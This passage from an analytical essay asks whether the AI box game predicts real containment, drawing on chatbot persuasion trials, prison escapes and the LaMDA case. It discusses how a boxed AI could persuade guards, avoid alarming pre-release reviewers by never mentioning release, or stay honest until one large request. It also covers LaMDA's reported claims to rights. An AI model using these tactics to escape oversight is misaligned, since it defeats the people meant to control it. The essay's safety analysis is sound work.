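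The water dispute partly answers this, since the role players predicted the outcome correctly nine times out of ten even though the two countries were preparing for war. But that dispute ended peacefully, and frightened ministers and relaxed students might both prefer to share a river, for different reasons. Fear could well change a decision about whether to let an AI out of the box.

### From the conflicts to the box

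The length of a box game may not matter much. Green's students had at most an hour to role-play disputes that lasted much longer in real life. Some complained that this was too short, but their decisions matched the real ones well. Armstrong also cites a study that compared simple and elaborate role plays between doctors and patients and found few differences.

However, each of those disputes ended in a single decision, whereas a guard has to make the same decision every day. If a guard has a 1 per cent chance of releasing the AI on any given day, and the days are independent, the chance of a release within 100 days is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. An experimenter who ran one evening's game with each of 20 such guards would most likely see no releases. Even a short game that represents one conversation quite well may therefore be badly misleading about the risk over months of guarding.

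A box game between people who know each other is less likely to predict what a real guard would do. Green's students acted out quarrels between people with years of shared history, and their role plays predicted well even though the students lacked that history. In the box game, the players may have a real relationship that their characters lack. datawitch was talking to a housemate, Ra, and would have to go on living with Ra after the game. A guard has no such reason to be kind to an AI, unless they have grown fond of it during months of conversation. In that case, two friends might represent the guard's situation better than two strangers would.

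Armstrong recommends role play when two parties are in conflict, the change is large and there are few similar cases to learn from, which seems to support using the box game. Experts have no relevant experience of an unprecedented situation, so role play should have its greatest advantage over them there. But his advice is about which method to prefer, and the best one available may still be bad. Green could show that role play worked for strikes and takeovers because he knew how they had ended.

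The box game differs most from these studies in its casting. Armstrong found little evidence that it matters whether the actors resemble the people they represent, and Green's students did well as nurses, managers and government ministers. But those roles were all human. In the box game, a human plays a mind far more capable than any human and has to think of everything that mind would say. Even if the gatekeeper player responds just as a real guard would, they may be responding to things a real AI would not say.

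## Persuasion measured outside the game

Researchers can now study persuasion with an actual AI instead of a human playing one. The chatbots are not the superhuman AI of the story, and the participants are members of the public rather than guards. But the participants aren't playing a game, and they are randomly assigned to hear the arguments or not, so the results show how much typed words alone can change what someone thinks or does.

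### Trials with chatbots

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for one side, except in a control group. After talking to the most persuasive version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, people ended up about 12 points closer to its side than the control group. In one of the experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o changed people's ratings 41 per cent more than a short written message from the same model. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

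Almost everyone who has played the AI in a box game has been human, so it would help to know how persuasive humans are compared with AI models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several groups of people across 18,978 text conversations. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's opinions by about 8 points and the models by about 13. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but they did not become detectably more persuasive.

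The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, they did no better than the coached debaters. The person playing the AI in the box game also types at human speed, so the game probably understates how persuasive even current models would be. A laboratory could make its box safer by limiting how many words the AI can send and how fast.

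These effects also extend to small real choices. In the last study in that series, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, gave 21 pence more on average than a control group. Those who had talked to professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the same charity, gave 7 pence more than the control group. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate trial in which 14,779 people were asked to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

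All these people had agreed to a conversation with someone trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot to use as they liked. With some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Four in ten of them never saw the chatbot mention basic income. Other participants had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

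The AI box protocol guarantees the more effective kind of conversation, because the gatekeeper has to keep talking for two hours to someone who wants to be let out. A real guard might talk to the AI only about its work and leave when it changed the subject, which would be closer to the eight-week condition. Even in that condition, users rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less inclined to keep using it.

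### From an opinion to a decision

The trial with the debaters produced the result closest to what Person2 predicted. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after a quarter of an hour of typed conversation with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans. Some people would have drifted across the middle of the scale without being persuaded, but the gap between AI and humans is too large to be drift.

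But none of these people had announced beforehand that nobody could persuade them, and none stood to win money by holding out. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have settled views on it. Their openly persuasive conversation had, if anything, less effect on people with views further from the middle, although this result depended on how they analysed the data. Sly, who thought words were a weak way to persuade a committed person, could accept all these results and still expect to win.

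The average shift in opinion is also a poor guide to how many people will cross a threshold. Suppose guards rate their willingness to open the box from 0 to 100, and a guard opens it at any rating above 50. Before they talk to the AI, their ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 12, so about 0.6 per cent of them would open it. If a conversation raises every rating by 13 points, the average guard is still clearly against release at 33, but about 8 per cent would now open the box. With 12 such guards, any of whom could open it alone, the chance that at least one does rises from about 7 per cent to 62 per cent.

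A guard in the box game can't undo the decision to release the AI, whereas people can change their minds about a policy the next day. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later and found that the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If the effect faded after a guard had opened the box, the guard could only regret it, as SoundLogic came to regret releasing Tuxedage's AI. A laboratory could benefit from the fading by making its guards wait a month between deciding and acting, provided the AI could not talk to them in the meantime.

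In the petition trial, the conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters. The models got them to act on a view they already held. A guard who has privately come to think the AI deserves to be free may therefore be at greater risk of being persuaded to release it than one who disagrees, and asking guards whether the AI has changed their opinions would not reveal this risk.

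### Whether being persuaded is evidence

If the experiment is read as a logic puzzle, these trials are relevant to how much weight a fallible gatekeeper should give to the feeling of having been convinced, though none of them can show whether the gatekeeper ought to open the box.

For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues ran a quiz with 1,242 participants. They paid quiz takers for right answers and paid human persuaders for steering them to an assigned answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The quiz takers knew that their partner's input might not be helpful. They chose the assigned answer 67.5 per cent of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9 per cent when it was a human.

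People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent of the questions right. That rose to 82.4 per cent when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. In net terms, Claude corrected about 41 per cent of the mistakes people would have made alone and overturned about 22 per cent of their right answers. People were therefore about 1.9 times as likely to switch to Claude's answer when it was right as when it was wrong.

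We can apply this ratio to the gatekeeper who starts out 95 per cent sure that the AI is friendly and needs to be 99 per cent sure to release it. If a friendly AI is 1.9 times as likely to convince the gatekeeper as an unfriendly one, being convinced should raise the gatekeeper's confidence to only about 97 per cent, so the gatekeeper should still refuse. The ratio for a gatekeeper is probably closer to 1, because a gatekeeper has little independent knowledge of whether the AI is friendly, while quiz takers often know something about the question.

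The debaters' trial supports the same conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the factual claims made in the conversations and found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

The quiz takers learned from experience. Claude's success rate fell by about one percentage point with each question, while the human persuaders' rate stayed level. After confidently resisting Claude's argument for a wrong answer, quiz takers followed its advice 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. A guard who catches the AI in a lie would presumably trust it less too, but an AI seeking one large favour has good reason to be honest until it asks.

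### Stronger persuaders

The trend from smaller models to larger ones is a weak basis for extending these results to a superhuman AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training with ten times as much computing power adds 1.59 points of persuasion. At that rate, adding 30 points would take about 19 tenfold increases, which is impractical. They found a larger difference, of 3.5 points, between two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size but had received different training after the main run.

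So making models larger seems unlikely, on its own, to produce an AI that nobody can refuse. But the trend comes from models that persuaded people mostly by giving them many facts. A far more capable AI might use a method that none of these models tried, and extrapolating from their results would not predict its effect.

The same trial bears on Arepo's doubt that an AI player could know a gatekeeper well enough to tailor an argument to them. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added less than half a point on average. But the models had only a few facts, such as the person's age, politics and reasons for their opinion. None of these trials tested the kind of AI datawitch was worried about, one that had read years of their private chats.

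### Prisoners and their guards

Prison officers have a job much more like the gatekeeper's. A commenter on *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* argued that prisoners and staff play out the core of the game "a million times a day", with the prisoners losing almost every time. Another commenter, who worked in a hospital system, doubted that escapes were so rare and remembered two security alerts about patients who had escaped their escorts. They also asked whether the first commenter meant only escapes that guards had assisted. Only those escapes are relevant here, because outrunning an escort doesn't involve persuasion.

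In the year to March 2026, HMPPS (2026), the prison and probation service for England and Wales, recorded no escapes from prisons and 14 from escorts, for example on the way to court or hospital. Prison escapes have not exceeded four in any year since 2005. The *Offender Management Statistics Bulletin, England and Wales* (2026) gives the prison population at the end of March 2026 as 87,342. Even if staff had agreed to all 14 escapes, which is very unlikely, the first commenter would be right that prisoners hardly ever talk their way out.

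The service also released 192 prisoners by mistake, nearly 14 times as many as escaped. HMPPS gives miscalculated sentences and misplaced warrants as examples, and it counts a release as an error only if nobody caused it deliberately. Yudkowsky's protocol excludes mistakes by the gatekeeper, so the box game leaves out the far more common failure in these figures. Another reader of datawitch's post, who compared AI to fire, wanted to assume that careless people would let AIs out all the time, and to put further boxes around the first one.

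Prisoners have more success in persuading staff to do things short of helping them escape. The Ministry of Justice's *Prison Officers* (2026), an answer to a parliamentary question, reports that no officers were convicted of misconduct over inappropriate relationships with prisoners in 2020, and 15 were in 2025. The Independent's *Surge in prison officers investigated over inappropriate relationships with inmates* found that investigations of such relationships rose from 51 to 144 in five years. Some of the increase may come from stricter enforcement, and a relationship is not an escape, but these officers had also taken a job in which they were supposed to keep their distance.

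In June 2015 two murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from the Clinton Correctional Facility in New York with the help of staff. The office of the state's inspector general, Catherine Leahy Scott, conducted more than 175 interviews, including with Sweat (Rockefeller Institute, *Ten Years Later*). She found that two prison workers had given the men the tools they used to cut through steel walls and pipes (Virtanen, 2016, *Upstate prison escapees had plans to go to Mexico*). One of them, Joyce Mitchell, a tailor shop worker, also brought Matt a road atlas and called about renting cabins. Sweat told investigators that he had written her love notes merely to "placate her", according to WTSP, a Florida television station.

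Mitchell did not open a gate, and the prisoners would not have won under the protocol's rules because no gatekeeper voluntarily released them. They got what they needed in pieces, like the AI player who obtained hospital databases and nanobots and still lost. The prison also had a rule that should have stopped her. Staff were supposed to search one another's belongings routinely but did not, according to WAMC's *IG Report Finds Multiple Failings In Clinton Correctional Prison Break* (2016). Anyone reassured by the prison statistics is relying on rules like this one as much as on individual guards' firmness.

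*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, a LessWrong essay, argues that the people who have played gatekeeper were weak opponents because they think about strange AI scenarios and are unusually willing to change their minds in response to an argument. Its author doubts that Yudkowsky could talk a prison guard into releasing him in a few hours. The author would prefer gatekeepers like Tolkien's hobbits, who have a simple morality and do not reflect much on their beliefs. People chosen or trained to keep their beliefs whatever arguments they hear, perhaps prison guards or spies, might be better still.

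A reader replied that most prisoners have little to offer or threaten, that a guard who lets one go will almost certainly be caught, and that the prisoner then must spend a lifetime in hiding. Someone else pointed out that a person who released a dangerous AI might go to prison too. That is a fair answer about the guard's risk, but a prisoner still has less to offer than an AI that might be able to cure cancer.

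Prison officers also have no authority to decide who should go free. That decision belongs to a court or a parole board, so an officer can believe that a prisoner is innocent and still lock the cell. Parole boards regularly release people, partly because of what the prisoners tell them. Yudkowsky's gatekeeper both guards the AI and judges its case. The prison figures are therefore better evidence that a laboratory should separate these two jobs than of what a gatekeeper with both would do.

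### An engineer who took a system's side

In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, became convinced that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was a person. According to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022), his job was to find out whether it showed prejudice, for instance against certain religions. Lemoine wrote in an internal document, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, that nobody could answer the question definitively yet but that the company should take it seriously. Executives reviewed and dismissed his evidence, and he made his conversations with LaMDA public.

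Lemoine said LaMDA had been consistent for six months about what it wanted and what rights it had. He wrote that it wanted "to be acknowledged as an employee of Google rather than as property" (quoted in SCIFI.radio), and complained that only a handful of people at Google thought its consent mattered. When he posted the interview online, he wrote that Google might call this sharing proprietary property, but that he called it sharing a discussion with "one of my coworkers" (quoted in Dazed). The published conversation combined several sessions, and Lemoine (2022) said he had edited some of his own prompts but none of LaMDA's replies.

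Google put Lemoine on leave in June and later fired him. According to TechTarget, the company called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies. Popular Science, citing the *New York Times*, noted that hundreds of other Google researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and reached a different conclusion. Lemoine still believed his claims when Futurism interviewed him later.

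Lemoine's case is better evidence than a box game in one respect, because he had a real job at stake and lost it. It is weaker in other respects, because he had never agreed to resist LaMDA and there is no sign that anyone had instructed it to persuade him. TechTarget also traces his belief partly to his religious views, so he may have been more open to it than his colleagues even before the first conversation.

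He also could not have released LaMDA himself. He could only make its case to people with the authority to act on it, and they said no. Google was in effect using the arrangement Sandberg proposed in 2002, with a group in place of the lone gatekeeper, and it worked. If each of those hundreds of employees had been able to release the model alone, it would have taken only one sympathiser to let it out.

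In August 2025, many users who had become attached to GPT-4o protested when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Within days, the company gave paying subscribers access to the older model again. This was very different from letting an AI out of a box, because the users were customers who missed a product and OpenAI could easily withdraw it again. But their attachment did lead the company to reverse a decision about a model, without any request from the model.

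### Whether anyone guards the box

All of this may be irrelevant if nobody has the gatekeeper's job. A commenter on datawitch's post thought it was a little silly, in retrospect, to have assumed that a company would isolate a dangerous AI until it had proof that the AI was safe. The commenter argued that the company would instead connect the AI to the internet, and then to everyone's email and calendars, to pay for its research. datawitch agreed that in real life "we don't even try to use AI boxes", and recalled that OpenAI and Google had given their models internet access within months of launching them.

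Web search is now so common in chatbots that Velez and colleagues included it in the one they built in 2026 to study systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies gave their assistants web search because people wanted them to look things up, and no AI had to persuade a gatekeeper to allow it.

Another commenter gave a good reply to the objection. Companies screen their models before releasing them, and as part of the screening a person reads what the model has written and decides whether it is fit to release. That person is a gatekeeper whose approval has real consequences. The commenter suspected that many employees of the leading laboratories think, as Person1 did, that nobody could persuade them to give approval wrongly, and considered them overconfident.

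However, the employee's task differs from the one in the game. Yudkowsky's gatekeeper starts out opposed to release, and the AI has to change their mind, whereas a reviewer at a company with a product to sell is more likely to start out in favor and look for a reason to stop. To get past such a reviewer, an AI would only have to avoid causing alarm, and it might do that best by never mentioning its release.

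This doesn't affect the puzzle reading, since a decision problem has the same answer whether or not anyone faces it. It is a problem for the roleplay reading, because a faithful portrayal of a guard tells us little about companies that employ reviewers. To simulate a reviewer, the gatekeeper player would need test results, a launch date and several colleagues who want the product released, and the AI player would win if nobody objected.
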